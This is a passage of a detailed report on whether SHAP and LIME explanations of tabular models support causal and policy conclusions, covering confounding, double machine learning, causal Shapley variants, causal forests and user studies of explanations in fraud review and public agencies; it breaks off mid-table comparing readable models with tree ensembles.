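The model can still forecast renewals well. Customers who report more bugs do renew more often, so a finance department could use the model to estimate next year's revenue. The errors appear when a manager uses the same plots to decide what to change.

The unmeasured confounder is how much a customer needs the product. Customers who need it more use it more, so they run into more bugs, and they are also more likely to report them. They renew more often despite the bugs. Sales staff give larger discounts to customers who seem less interested, and those customers often leave anyway.

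In the simulation, differences in customers' need can easily hide the discount's real effect on renewal. For a customer with a 50% chance of renewing, raising the discount from zero to 50% would increase that chance to about 54%, while raising need by one standard deviation would increase it to about 78%. Customers with that much more need also typically get discounts about six percentage points smaller. Because the model has no data on need, it associates smaller discounts with a higher chance of renewal.

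Advertising is a different case, because the data contain everything needed to estimate its effect correctly. The company spends more on customers who use the product often or have recently had an upgrade, and both raise renewals. Advertising spending summarises the two in one number, and XGBoost favours simple models, so it relies partly on that number instead of on the two real causes.

Sales calls do raise renewals, partly because they lead to further interactions with the customer. About 40% of the effect of an extra call comes through these interactions, according to the simulation's formulas. The model includes interactions as a separate feature, so the explanation attributes part of the calls' effect to that feature. Dropping interactions from the model gives a better estimate for sales calls. The earlier example of a training course that leads to a certificate raises the same problem.

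SHAP estimates the economy's effect correctly because the simulation draws the economy at random, independently of every other feature and of the customer's need. The SHAP software can group features that carry overlapping information, which helps an analyst notice the problem with advertising, but this grouping cannot reveal an unmeasured confounder. Discounts and reported bugs both look fairly independent of the other measured features, yet SHAP estimates their effects incorrectly.

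### What adjustment can and cannot repair

When the data include all the confounders, an analyst can estimate the effect of one chosen feature directly. Dillon and colleagues use double machine learning, which has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the chosen feature from the possible confounders.
2. Train a second model to predict the outcome from the same confounders.
3. Regress the errors of the second model on the errors of the first.

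If T is the chosen feature, Y the outcome, and T̂ and Ŷ their predictions, the estimated effect is

θ = Σ (T − T̂)(Y − Ŷ) / Σ (T − T̂)².

The method compares people whose value of the feature is higher or lower than expected from their other characteristics. The first two models should predict only cases outside their training data, because otherwise overfitting can distort the errors.

The earlier unemployment example, in which poor health explains the whole difference between town and countryside, is small enough to check by hand. Among 100 rural and 100 town jobseekers without low schooling, 60 of the rural jobseekers and 20 of those in town are in poor health. The risk of long-term unemployment is 30% in poor health and 5% in good health, wherever people live. Of the people in poor health, 75% are rural, so the first model gives them a 75% chance of being rural. It gives people in good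 health a 33% chance. The second model predicts unemployment risks of 30% and 5%. These match the true risks in both places, so its errors average zero for rural and town jobseekers alike, and the estimated effect of address is zero.

Without data on health, the first model predicts a 50% chance of a rural address for everyone, and the second predicts a risk of 15% for everyone. The actual risk is 20% for rural jobseekers and 10% for town jobseekers. The first model's errors are therefore +0.5 for rural jobseekers and −0.5 for town jobseekers, and the second model's are +5 and −5 points, so the estimated effect is 10 points. The same procedure gives the right answer only when the office has recorded health.

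Double machine learning gave a p-value of 0.85 for advertising, so it correctly found no evidence of an effect, though this is weaker than evidence that there is no effect. In the simulation, a customer's usage and last upgrade almost determine the advertising spending. For someone who uses the product on half of all days and has had no recent upgrade, spending is always between 0.45 and 0.495. The analyst can estimate the effect of advertising only from this small remaining variation, so a report should give the confidence interval as well as the p-value.

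With all seven other features as controls, the method estimated a large negative effect for discounts, although the true effect is positive. Adjusting for the measured features cannot correct this, because the data do not include the customer's need. The company would have to measure need or a close proxy, or find variation in discounts that is unrelated to need.

A randomised trial creates such variation. If the company assigned discounts by lottery, customers with large and small discounts would have the same need on average, and a comparison of their renewal rates would show the effect. When a full trial is impossible, Dillon and colleagues point to methods that use partial randomisation or something similar:

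- An instrumental variable is a random nudge towards the treatment, such as a letter inviting some jobseekers to a course.
- Difference-in-differences compares changes over time between places that introduce a programme earlier and later.
- Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cut-off for eligibility.

Each method needs its own assumptions. Using the letter, for instance, requires assuming that it affects employment only by getting people to attend the course. But an official can discuss such an assumption in concrete terms, which is much harder with a bar chart of SHAP values.

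### When an extra feature creates a false effect

Dillon and colleagues suggest that controlling for a feature is generally safer when an analyst is unsure. They reason that an unnecessary control tends to hide or split a real effect, while a missing control tends to produce a false one. This is often true, but an unnecessary control can also produce a false effect.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example with two features. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to check for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In their simulation,

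glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Breakfast has no connection with diabetes, so on its own the amount of carbohydrate is useless for predicting it. Once the doctor knows the glucose level, it becomes very informative. By the formulas of the simulation, a patient with a glucose level of 125 has about a 96% chance of having diabetes after a breakfast with 20 units of carbohydrate, but only about a 3% chance after one with 60 units. The larger breakfast already explains the high reading.

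Shapley values average over both situations, so they give a large breakfast a negative value. A causal reading would imply that eating more carbohydrate protects against diabetes. Glucose is a collider, a variable with two separate causes. Once an analyst knows its value, the two causes become related even if they were unrelated before.

Here the apparent role of carbohydrates changes from none to negative. In a second simulation, with three features, the ordinary Shapley values reverse the direction of an effect. Raising body mass index from 25 to 35 increases the risk of diabetes from about 12% to 27%. But the model also uses two blood sugar measurements, which both diabetes and a high body mass index raise, and the Shapley values for a high body mass index are negative.

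Policy data can contain colliders too. Both poverty and a recent wedding can put a household into debt. If a model uses debt to predict poverty, a recent wedding could therefore seem to protect against poverty.

Martin and Haufe propose a correction, which they call cc-Shapley. In each step of the Shapley calculation, they treat the other known features, S, as if someone had set their values instead of observing them. The contribution of feature X is then

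E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

Carbohydrates now get a value of zero, because setting a glucose level by hand would reveal nothing about whether someone has diabetes or what they ate for breakfast. In the second simulation, the value for a high body mass index becomes positive again.

The correction has drawbacks. The values no longer add up to the prediction minus the baseline. Each feature requires two fitted models for every set of the other features, and with 20 features there are 524,288 such sets for each feature. The analyst also has to know the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

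Even then, cc-Shapley values do not show what a policy would change. Glucose still gets a large value because it is a good sign of diabetes, but in this simulation lowering someone's glucose would not remove the diabetes that caused it. Another variant, do-Shapley, counts only causal effects on the outcome, and it gives both glucose and carbohydrates a value of zero. An analyst looking for something to change would therefore want do-Shapley, although cc-Shapley is the better choice for finding symptoms.

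### Shapley values that use a causal graph

*Causal Shapley Values* takes another approach. It keeps the model's prediction as the thing to explain but changes the value function to

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ].

The known features take the person's values as if someone had set them in the real world, and the unknown features respond according to the causal graph. Software labels the marginal value function "interventional", but in that function the unknown features do not respond to the known ones.

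The earlier model that uses only schooling shows what the graph adds. It predicts a risk of 30% for people with low schooling and 10% for everyone else, and 80% of rural jobseekers have low schooling compared with 20% in town. For a rural jobseeker with low schooling, SHAP has 10 points to divide:

| Why schooling and address are related | Schooling | Address |
|---|---|---|
| Growing up in the countryside leads to low schooling | 7 | 3 |
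| Low schooling leads people to move to the countryside | 10 | 0 |
| Parents' poverty leads to both | 10 | 0 |

In the first case, if people were given a rural address, 80% of them would have low schooling and the average prediction would rise by 6 points. Address therefore gets 3 points, as it does under the conditional rule. In the other two cases, a rural address would not change people's schooling, so address gets no points, as under the marginal rule. The conditional and marginal rules each give the same split in all three cases, so neither can distinguish them.

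The method can also separate direct from indirect effects. In the first case, all 3 points for address are indirect because address acts only through schooling. An asymmetric version always puts causes before their effects, which would give address the full 6 points and schooling 4. *Causal Shapley Values* suggests that this version may be preferable when the order of events is clear, but warns that it is more sensitive to mistakes in the graph.

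The paper illustrates the method with a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, the temperature was about 13 °C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals. The marginal SHAP values were almost the same for both days, with the largest contribution coming from temperature. The causal values also included a contribution from the season, and they differed between the days because 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December.

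Analysts seldom know the causal graph, and the paper calls requiring a fully specified causal model "hardly realistic". Its method instead requires a rough order of groups of features, such as season before weather, and a judgement about whether the features within a group influence each other or share a hidden cause. Both are easier to supply for season and weather than for income, health, schooling and address, each of which may affect the others over a lifetime.

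Some researchers try to learn the graph from data, but this replaces one set of assumptions with another. Martin and Haufe, for example, use an algorithm that requires linear relationships and non-normal noise. Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* mentions a more cautious study of COVID-19 and social disadvantage in the United States, which considered three plausible partial graphs. If the conclusions change from one graph to another, a policymaker should know that before acting on them.

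A correct graph of the features is still not enough, because the formula averages the model's predictions, not actual outcomes. Suppose a hidden confounder, poor health, has led the four-cell model to predict higher risks for rural jobseekers, although moving would change nobody's risk. If schooling and address are related only through a common cause, the causal Shapley values equal the marginal ones, 13 points for schooling and 8 for address. *Causal Shapley Values* describes its values as an attempt to estimate a feature's total effect on the target. They can do so only if the model has learned the causal relationship between the features and the outcome.

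### Causal forests and how to explain them

Double machine learning, in the form described above, gives one average effect. Policymakers often also want to know who benefits most from a programme. A causal forest estimates the effect for people with particular characteristics,

τ(x) = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x ],

where Y(1) is a person's outcome with the programme and Y(0) the outcome without it.

Like double machine learning, the method starts by predicting participation and the outcome from people's characteristics and keeping the errors. It then grows a forest whose splits separate people with different effects. To estimate the effect for one person, it weights every other person based on how often the two fall in the same leaf. The estimate is the slope from a regression of the outcome errors on the participation errors, using these weights.

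*Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist, 2026) lists the assumptions needed to estimate treatment effects. The data must include every confounder. People of every kind must have some chance of taking part and some chance of not taking part. Each person's recorded outcome must be the outcome under the treatment they received. Randomisation satisfies the first two assumptions, but an analyst using ordinary administrative records has to argue for them.

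Causal forests estimate a programme's effects, which is more useful than the predictions ordinary forests make, but they are harder to scrutinise. An analysis involves at least three models, and an explanation of the final one does not show whether the first two have removed the confounding. Nobody observes the same person both with and without the programme, so analysts cannot check the estimates against true individual effects. Officials also tend to use the results to redesign a programme, not to make automatic decisions about individuals. Someone who wants to challenge the new design therefore needs to know how the model works and how the officials interpreted it.

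TreeSHAP does not apply directly to causal forests. It explains each tree and adds up the results, but a causal forest pools the weights from all its trees before calculating a ratio, so its estimate is not a sum of the trees' predictions. Patinier and colleagues propose either training a boosted-tree model to imitate the causal forest or calculating an effect within each tree and averaging these effects. Both methods allow an additive explanation of the estimated effects.

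They then compared their own method of dividing the effects among features with TreeSHAP. In simulated data with independent features, the two performed about equally well. With correlated features, their method recovered the contributions of individual features better. However, in one such test the forest explained only about 40% of the true variation in effects, which limits how accurate any explanation based on it can be.

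A SHAP value for an estimated effect shows how much a characteristic contributes to the difference between a person's estimated effect and the average effect. Suppose a training course lowers the risk of long-term unemployment by 12 points for people with low schooling and by 4 points for everyone else, and the two groups are equally large. The average reduction is 8 points, so low schooling gets a SHAP value of 4 additional points. This means that the course helps people with low schooling more, not that low schooling reduces the risk of unemployment or that the course would help someone less if they had stayed at school longer.

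The same caution applies when the treatment is randomly assigned. Patinier and colleagues analysed an American survey that randomly asked people whether the country spends too much on "welfare" or on "assistance to the poor". About 48% answered "too much" to the first wording and 11% to the second. Because the wording was assigned at random, this 37-point difference is a causal effect of the wording. Political views accounted for 52% of the variation in the estimated effects, and the effect was about 5 points stronger among conservatives than among liberals. But the survey did not randomly assign political views, so these results don't show what would happen if people changed their views.

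These explanations also need margins of error, which the method of Patinier and colleagues does not provide. For linear models with interactions between pairs of features, *B-SLIM* (2026) calculates Shapley values of treatment effects directly from the coefficients and gives a range of plausible values for each feature's importance. These models are less flexible than forests.

Explaining treatment effects does not identify the confounders either. Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, distinguish four things that an analyst might explain with Shapley values:

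| What the analyst explains | What a feature's value describes |
|---|---|
| Who receives the treatment | How the feature helps to predict treatment |
| The outcome | How the feature helps to predict the outcome |
| The treatment effect | How the effect differs with the feature |
| Confounding bias | How far leaving the feature out distorts the estimated effect |

In the health example, moving to the countryside has no effect on anybody. SHAP applied to the true effect would therefore give health a value of zero, although health is the only confounder. ConfoundingSHAP instead starts with the 10-point difference between rural and town jobseekers. Adjusting for health removes the whole difference, so health gets all 10 points.

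Brockschmidt and colleagues tested the method on data from a randomised HIV trial, which should have no confounding, and the values were close to zero. In a study of intensive care patients, the method picked out a score of how ill patients were on arrival, which plausibly affects both treatment and survival. The method can rank only measured confounders. It assumes that the estimate adjusted for all the measured features is correct, so values near zero do not rule out an unmeasured confounder.

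### When is a causal reading reasonable?

The best case for reading an ordinary model causally applies to one feature at a time. Suppose that the other features include every confounder of the chosen feature, that none of them is a consequence of it, and that the data cover the relevant combinations. If the model has also learned the true average outcome for each combination of features, then

E[ f(x, X_rest) ] = E[ Y | do(X = x) ].

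The left side is the height of the partial dependence curve at x, which is also the marginal value function when only one feature is known. Under these conditions, the curve shows what would happen if someone changed the feature.

The advertising example shows how demanding the conditions are. The data included every confounder of advertising, and no other feature was a consequence of it. The model still gave advertising a positive effect because it had not learned the true function. Even a highly accurate model can make this error, since two overlapping features can replace each other with little loss of accuracy. Double machine learning is safer here because it first removes the part of advertising that the confounders can predict, then estimates the effect.

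The conditions for a causal reading may also hold for one feature but not another. If schooling affects income and both affect health, schooling may be a suitable control when estimating the effect of income, but controlling for income would hide the part of schooling's effect that passes through income. Readers of a bar chart with 20 features may interpret every bar causally, but a single set of controls will rarely justify all of those interpretations.

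SHAP plots are much stronger evidence of a policy's effect when the data come from an experiment. If an office assigns a training course by lottery, attendance is unrelated to health, motivation and everything else that preceded it. The SHAP plot for the course can then approximate its effect, if the model is good and leaves out consequences of the course, such as certificates. But a simple comparison of average outcomes gives the average effect with a standard error, without any explanation method. SHAP might suggest which groups benefit more, but when features interact, even a perfect model's SHAP plot can misstate the effect for a group. The lottery also provides no evidence about the effects of the model's other features.

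A more modest use of explanations is to generate hypotheses, which suits a search through hundreds of features for something worth testing. Han does this in suggesting that officials investigate subsidies in low-income areas with little broadband. Bluwstein and colleagues claim more than a hypothesis when they conclude that certain conditions make a country more vulnerable to a financial crisis.

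The subscription example gives some idea of how well such a search might work. A manager who tested the three highest-ranked features would find that advertising and bug reports had no effect and that discounts had the opposite effect to the one shown in the plot, so the trials would protect the company from all three mistakes. But a manager who tested only the features that seemed to help would never try larger discounts, which do raise renewals, though they may not be worth their cost. One simulation does not show how often this happens, but it is a reason to choose hypotheses using theory and earlier trials as well as SHAP rankings.

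### When people respond to the rule

A policy can also change the pattern a model relies on. Using a predictive model means assuming that people will keep behaving as they did in the training data. If a government uses the model to decide who receives money, people have a reason to behave differently.

*Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (Pritadrajati, 2026) describes evidence from Indonesia, which made large cash transfers to poorer households in 2005, 2008 and 2013. The later rounds ranked households partly by employment status and occupation. In the first year after these rounds, employment fell by about 2% and formal employment by about 8%, relative to their averages. The main change was that fewer recipients moved into formal jobs, not that more left them.

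The likely reason, according to Pritadrajati, is that households feared losing future help if a formal job made their income visible to the government. The Indonesian effects were modest and short-lived. Formal employment also fell in Uruguay, where eligibility depended explicitly on registered earnings. Pritadrajati also cites a review of seven randomised trials in six countries, which did not find that adults consistently worked less when they received cash. The concern is therefore mainly about particular eligibility rules, not cash transfers in general.

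Such responses could make a model less accurate. Suppose that 60 of every 100 households without a formal job are poor, so informal work is a useful sign of poverty. The government starts to use it for eligibility, and another 20 households that are not poor go without formal jobs to be eligible. The share of informal households that are poor falls from 60% to 50% (60 of 120). A model trained before the change would overstate the risk of poverty in this group, and its SHAP plot would still show the old pattern.

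Explanations could make this more likely by showing people which features count. They could also reduce needless caution, if households learned that taking a formal job would not end their benefits. Pritadrajati similarly asks whether opaque models might leave people unable to adjust their behaviour, or make them avoid any change that could risk their benefits. There is little evidence on how people respond when algorithms decide eligibility. An agency introducing such a system could collect some by starting it in randomly chosen districts and comparing formal employment there with formal employment in the others.

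## Do the explanations help officials decide better?

In the most careful experiments, SHAP and LIME have not reliably improved people's decisions, although they have often made people more confident. Most of this evidence comes from people who review individual cases, such as possibly fraudulent card payments. The few studies of public employees cover caseworkers and police officers, not the officials who set budgets or rules.

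### Eight versions of Shapley values, no reliable gain in accuracy

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight value functions with a control condition with no explanation. Thirty-seven people completed 3,735 case reviews, about 100 each. Only five were professional fraud analysts, but two thirds of the group already knew Shapley values. The cases came from five datasets, including real card payments and the German credit records. The models were logistic regression and boosted trees.

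For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and the person's data. Except in the control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They judged whether the case was risky, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

The table gives odds ratios. The ranges in brackets are approximate 95% confidence intervals, which follow from the paper's standard errors.

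| How the version fills in unknown features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) | 0.57 |
| Averages | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) | 1.17 |
| Random values from the whole range | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) | 0.79 |
| Marginal rule | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 1.18 |
| Marginal rule, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) | 1.52 |
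| Conditional rule | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 (1.23–2.03) | 1.23 |
| Values that would change the decision | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with scores in a chosen range ("filtered") | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) | 0.68 |

The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare having an explanation with having none, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. For accuracy, the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If someone is right in 80% of cases without an explanation, the odds are 4 to 1. A ratio of 1.19 raises them to 4.76 to 1, or 83% correct, and a ratio of 0.76 lowers them to 3.04 to 1, or 75%. For confidence, the ratio applies to the odds of giving a higher rating. Someone who felt strongly confident in 40% of cases without an explanation would feel that way in about 51% with the conditional version.

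All eight intervals for accuracy include 1, but they are wide enough that a particular version could still produce a useful gain. For the person who starts at 80%, the interval for the version with the highest ratio runs from 76% to 87%. However, the eight ratios average about 0.95, so there is no sign of a general benefit.

Confidence rose clearly for three versions and less clearly for a fourth. The paper's summary that explanations "consistently" increased confidence slightly overstates this, particularly for the marginal rule, which many analysts use. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation even when it is wrong. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a warning sign, but it does not show that people followed wrong scores more often. Participants made many more mistakes when the model's error was large (odds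 ratio 0.19). They may have followed the score, or those cases may have been hard for everyone.

Confidence was also a poor guide to whether the explanation itself was correct. The researchers used a neural network to estimate the Shapley values quickly, as a live payment system would need to. For the two versions that raised confidence most, the network's top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation only 63% and 53% of the time. For the other six, it matched 80% to 90% of the time.

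### Why scores of explanation quality did not help

Developers often compare explanation methods using numerical scores that require no human participants. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues calculated five of them. In every case, the version with the best score was one that participants found less clear than average:

| Quality score | What earns a good score | Best version | Its odds ratio for clarity |
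|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The model quickly becomes uncertain as the top-ranked features disappear | Zeros | 0.57 |
| Insertion | The model quickly becomes certain as they return | Filtered | 0.68 |
| Sparsity | A few features get most of the credit | Filtered | 0.68 |
| Sensitivity | Similar cases get similar explanations | Random values | 0.79 |
| Contrastivity | Cases with different decisions get different explanations | Filtered | 0.68 |

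A separate analysis of individual cases controlled for case difficulty and participants' experience. None of the scores was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence.

This is probably because these scores measure how an explanation relates to the model, while a reviewer wants to know about the case. An explanation can accurately describe how the model reached a wrong prediction without revealing that the prediction is wrong. It may also rely on a comparison that means little to the reader. Using zeros as the baseline, for example, can amount to comparing a loan applicant with someone aged zero who has no income.

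Sparsity was unlikely to help, because the screen showed four bars whether or not the remaining features mattered. No score could have predicted which version would improve decisions, because accuracy did not differ reliably between them. Developers can still use the scores to check their calculations, but an agency should not use them to choose an explanation method for its staff.

### Why the experiment has to copy the real task

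An experiment can make explanations look useful by simplifying the task. A 2021 study of fraud detection reported a significant gain in accuracy from explanations. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) repeated it under more realistic conditions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. The same three professional analysts reviewed transactions that an online retailer's random forest had scored.

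In that study, half the transactions were fraudulent, and analysts could only approve or decline them. The new study used the actual fraud rate among reviewed transactions, 15%, and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. It also measured lost revenue instead of relying on accuracy. The researchers assumed that declining a legitimate $100 purchase costs the retailer $80 in present and future sales, while approving a fraudulent one costs $300. Both errors lower accuracy equally, so approving every transaction would be 85% accurate, better than the analysts in any condition, even though it would miss every fraud.

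The analysts reviewed 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. Two conditions used fake explanations, made up of randomly chosen features or irrelevant details such as the seconds on the transaction's timestamp. TreeInterpreter is Saabas's older method for trees.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 s |
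| Data and model score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 s |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 s |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 s |

The model score made analysts much faster, mainly because they passed on fewer cases, and each pass added 600 seconds to the measured time. It also improved accuracy, but revenue losses did not fall reliably because the analysts still caught only about half of the frauds. Adding explanations did not significantly improve any measure. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by 16 and 14 seconds per case. Analysts using LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest losses, but neither differed significantly from the results with the score alone.

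Analysts said they were sure about a larger share of their decisions when they saw real explanations than when they saw the score alone, by more than 10 percentage points. Fake explanations did not have this effect, so the analysts could tell them apart from real ones. However, their decisions were about equally good with real and fake explanations.

Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The analysts also saw TreeSHAP before the other explanations and the fake ones last, so practice may account for some of the differences in speed. Both fraud studies involved researchers from Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, so they are not fully independent. Still, the 2024 experiment separates the effect of the explanation from that of the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier trial of SHAP with five anaesthetists for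 comparing the complete system only with unaided doctors, which left the explanations' contribution unknown.

In interviews, the analysts said they wanted to know how the highlighted features had related to past decisions, instead of getting a list of features. They also wanted the screen to direct them to the relevant information and save them time.

### How people read the plots

Even data scientists often misunderstand SHAP plots. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 197 of them. About half saw SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model, and the rest saw plots of a generalised additive model, which can be read directly as one curve per feature. Despite a tutorial, only 1.9% of participants across both groups could accurately say what the scores in the global importance chart represented, and 48% did not understand them at all. For explanations of single predictions,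 the figures were 5.6% and 54.6%. The SHAP group read its plots less accurately than the other group and found the task more demanding.

The researchers also gave some participants charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important appeared at the top. These participants were less confident in the model than those who saw correct charts, but about as willing to deploy it. Across all conditions, only 18.3% of participants gave the model a low rating for deployment.

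Training seems to help. People who had used machine learning for longer, or who read the plots more accurately, were less willing to deploy the model. Those who felt they understood the plots also tended to read them more accurately (correlation of 0.49).

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts about explanations under the European Union's data protection law. Some described a SHAP plot as uninformative or too difficult, and two thought it might mislead. One expert nevertheless thought it could help customers contest a decision by showing them where to inquire further.

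### Evidence from public agencies

Explanations can also lead caseworkers to focus on the wrong feature. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in which counsellors at a public employment service used an XGBoost model as a decision aid. The paper argues that an explanation can draw a counsellor's attention to a feature that conflicts with their beliefs, and away from other relevant features. The counsellor may then give the conflicting feature too much causal weight. For example, a counsellor who doubts that rural addresses matter might spend an interview thinking about the address and overlook a health problem the client mentions.

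*Just Like I Thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found a different pattern in an experiment where Dutch police officers used a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement, and explanations had no effect on their trust. This is some reassurance that officers won't follow a model blindly, but a model is most useful when it correctly disagrees with the person using it.

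An explanation designed for a specific question may do better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that information about bias led to fairer decisions in a mock parole task. The 48 participants came from an online platform and were not parole officials, and the researchers generated the explanations from random numbers, not a real model. The result supports matching an explanation to a question, but it is not evidence for SHAP or LIME.

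### Finding errors in the model

Defenders of explanations can reply that the benefit comes during model development, which these experiments don't test. If a developer uses a SHAP plot to find a fault before an agency adopts a model, every later decision benefits, even if caseworkers never see an explanation.

Kaur and colleagues tested this use directly by giving 11 data scientists a model of American incomes. Five worked with SHAP plots and six with the readable model. The researchers had planted several faults in the data. In one, they changed the recorded age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average, which made the predicted chance of a high income jump at that age. Four of the 11 noticed something suspicious. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems in the exercise. One SHAP user found that a separate test agreed with the plot and concluded that nothing was wrong.

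This shows that people can find errors with such plots, but not how much the plots helped, because nobody did the task without them. SHAP succeeded more clearly when Lundberg used it to detect two swapped operating rooms, although the researchers had planted that fault too. The pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk had a real fault, but its developers found it with models they could read directly. The argument for using SHAP to find errors is reasonable, but it only supports giving the plots to trained developers with a list of faults to look for, not adding them to every caseworker's screen.

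### From fraud reviewers to officials who set budgets

Fraud analysts, like caseworkers, act on individual predictions. An official who sets a budget usually sees one global ranking of features, decides once a year, and may never learn whether another choice would have worked better.

The odds ratios for accuracy and the extra seconds per case therefore don't apply to budget decisions. Officials would probably still find the charts hard to read, since the data scientists struggled with the same kind of global chart that appears in policy reports, and most officials have less statistical training. Overconfidence is plausible too, but these experiments did not test it for budget decisions. It could do more damage there than in fraud analysis, because one misread ranking can affect a whole programme rather than a single payment.

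Han argues that Shapley values are faithful enough for screening policies in the aggregate, even if they are unreliable for decisions about individuals. But the fraud studies show that explanations faithful to the model do not necessarily help officials make better choices. A ministry could test whether they help by using simulated districts in which it knows the effect of each programme. It would randomly assign officials to three groups and ask them all to divide the same budget. The first group would see only the outcome figures, the second would also see the model's predictions, and the third would see the predictions with a SHAP ranking. Comparing the groups would show whether the ranking improved the allocations or only made officials more confident in them.

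## When should an analyst use a readable model instead, and what should a SHAP or LIME report state?

An analyst should use a readable model when people need to check or contest the reasons for a decision, unless a tree ensemble is more accurate by a margin that matters for the task. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) goes further, arguing that agencies should avoid black boxes in decisions such as bail and parole, even when explanations accompany them. Rudin defines a black box as any function too complicated for a person to follow, which includes large tree ensembles.

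### Rudin's argument

Rudin calls it a myth that a more accurate model has to be harder to understand. She writes that simple models often do as well as random forests and boosted trees when the data are in tables and the features are meaningful. In her own work on electrical failures in New York City, algorithms trained on a fixed dataset differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Understanding the models helped her team more than the choice of algorithm did, because it led them to correct errors in the data.

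She also argues that an explanation cannot be completely faithful. If it matched the black box everywhere, it would be an equivalent model and nobody would need the original. If an explanation is right for 90% of cases, the reader cannot tell which 10% it gets wrong. This problem applies directly to LIME. SHAP has a different weakness, since models that behave in opposite ways can share the same SHAP values.

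Even a correct explanation may leave out too much to be useful. A black box also makes it hard to consider facts outside the data. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to judge the risk of reoffending. The score leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and many judges may not know this. Complicated systems are also more prone to human error. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, so if clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

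Rudin argues that if many different models fit the data about equally well (the Rashomon effect), at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. On records from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules based on age, sex and prior offences were about as accurate as COMPAS. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this comparison does not show that three rules can match a well-tuned tree ensemble.

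Rudin suggests two regulations. The stronger one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. An agency can adopt the weaker rule without waiting for a law.

### How an additive model works

The main readable alternative to a tree ensemble is an additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

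g(prediction) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

Here β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve. For a numerical outcome, g leaves the prediction unchanged. For a yes/no outcome, it usually converts the prediction to log odds. To get a prediction, an analyst finds the height of each curve at the person's value and adds these heights to β₀, so the curves and the constant are the whole model.

An additive model can also include terms for pairs of features. In the four-cell model with equal cells, the separate terms for schooling and address miss each true rate by 2.5 points, and a pair term supplies the rest:

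| Jobseeker | Constant | Schooling | Address | Pair | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low schooling, rural | 27.5 | +12.5 | +7.5 | +2.5 | 50% |
| Low schooling, town | 27.5 | +12.5 | −7.5 | −2.5 | 30% |
| Schooling not low, rural | 27.5 | −12.5 | +7.5 | −2.5 | 20% |
| Schooling not low, town | 27.5 | −12.5 | −7.5 | +2.5 | 10% |

SHAP would split the pair term between the two features, while the additive model shows it separately.

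An explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns these curves with boosted trees. It cycles through the features, fitting a small tree on each one to the remaining errors. Because each tree uses only one feature, all the trees for a feature add up to one curve, however many there are.

Adding pair terms to an EBM can improve its predictions greatly or hardly at all. In Koike's (2026) tests in *BAM*, they halved the typical error in predicting bicycle rentals, from 99.8 to 49.4, but raised the AUC for predicting diabetes only from 0.829 to 0.831.

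### How much accuracy does a readable model give up?

The best current evidence comes from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 51 datasets selected from 1,053 to represent realistic prediction tasks. It ranks methods by Elo rating, where a 400-point lead means an expected win on 91% of datasets. The ratings below come from *TabAbax* (2026), and the last column converts each gap to an expected share of wins. Except for Kumo-Tabular, the ratings are for tuned versions that combine several settings.

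| Method | Elo rating | Expected to beat the EBM on |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a pretrained model | 1,957 | 98% of datasets |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 71% |
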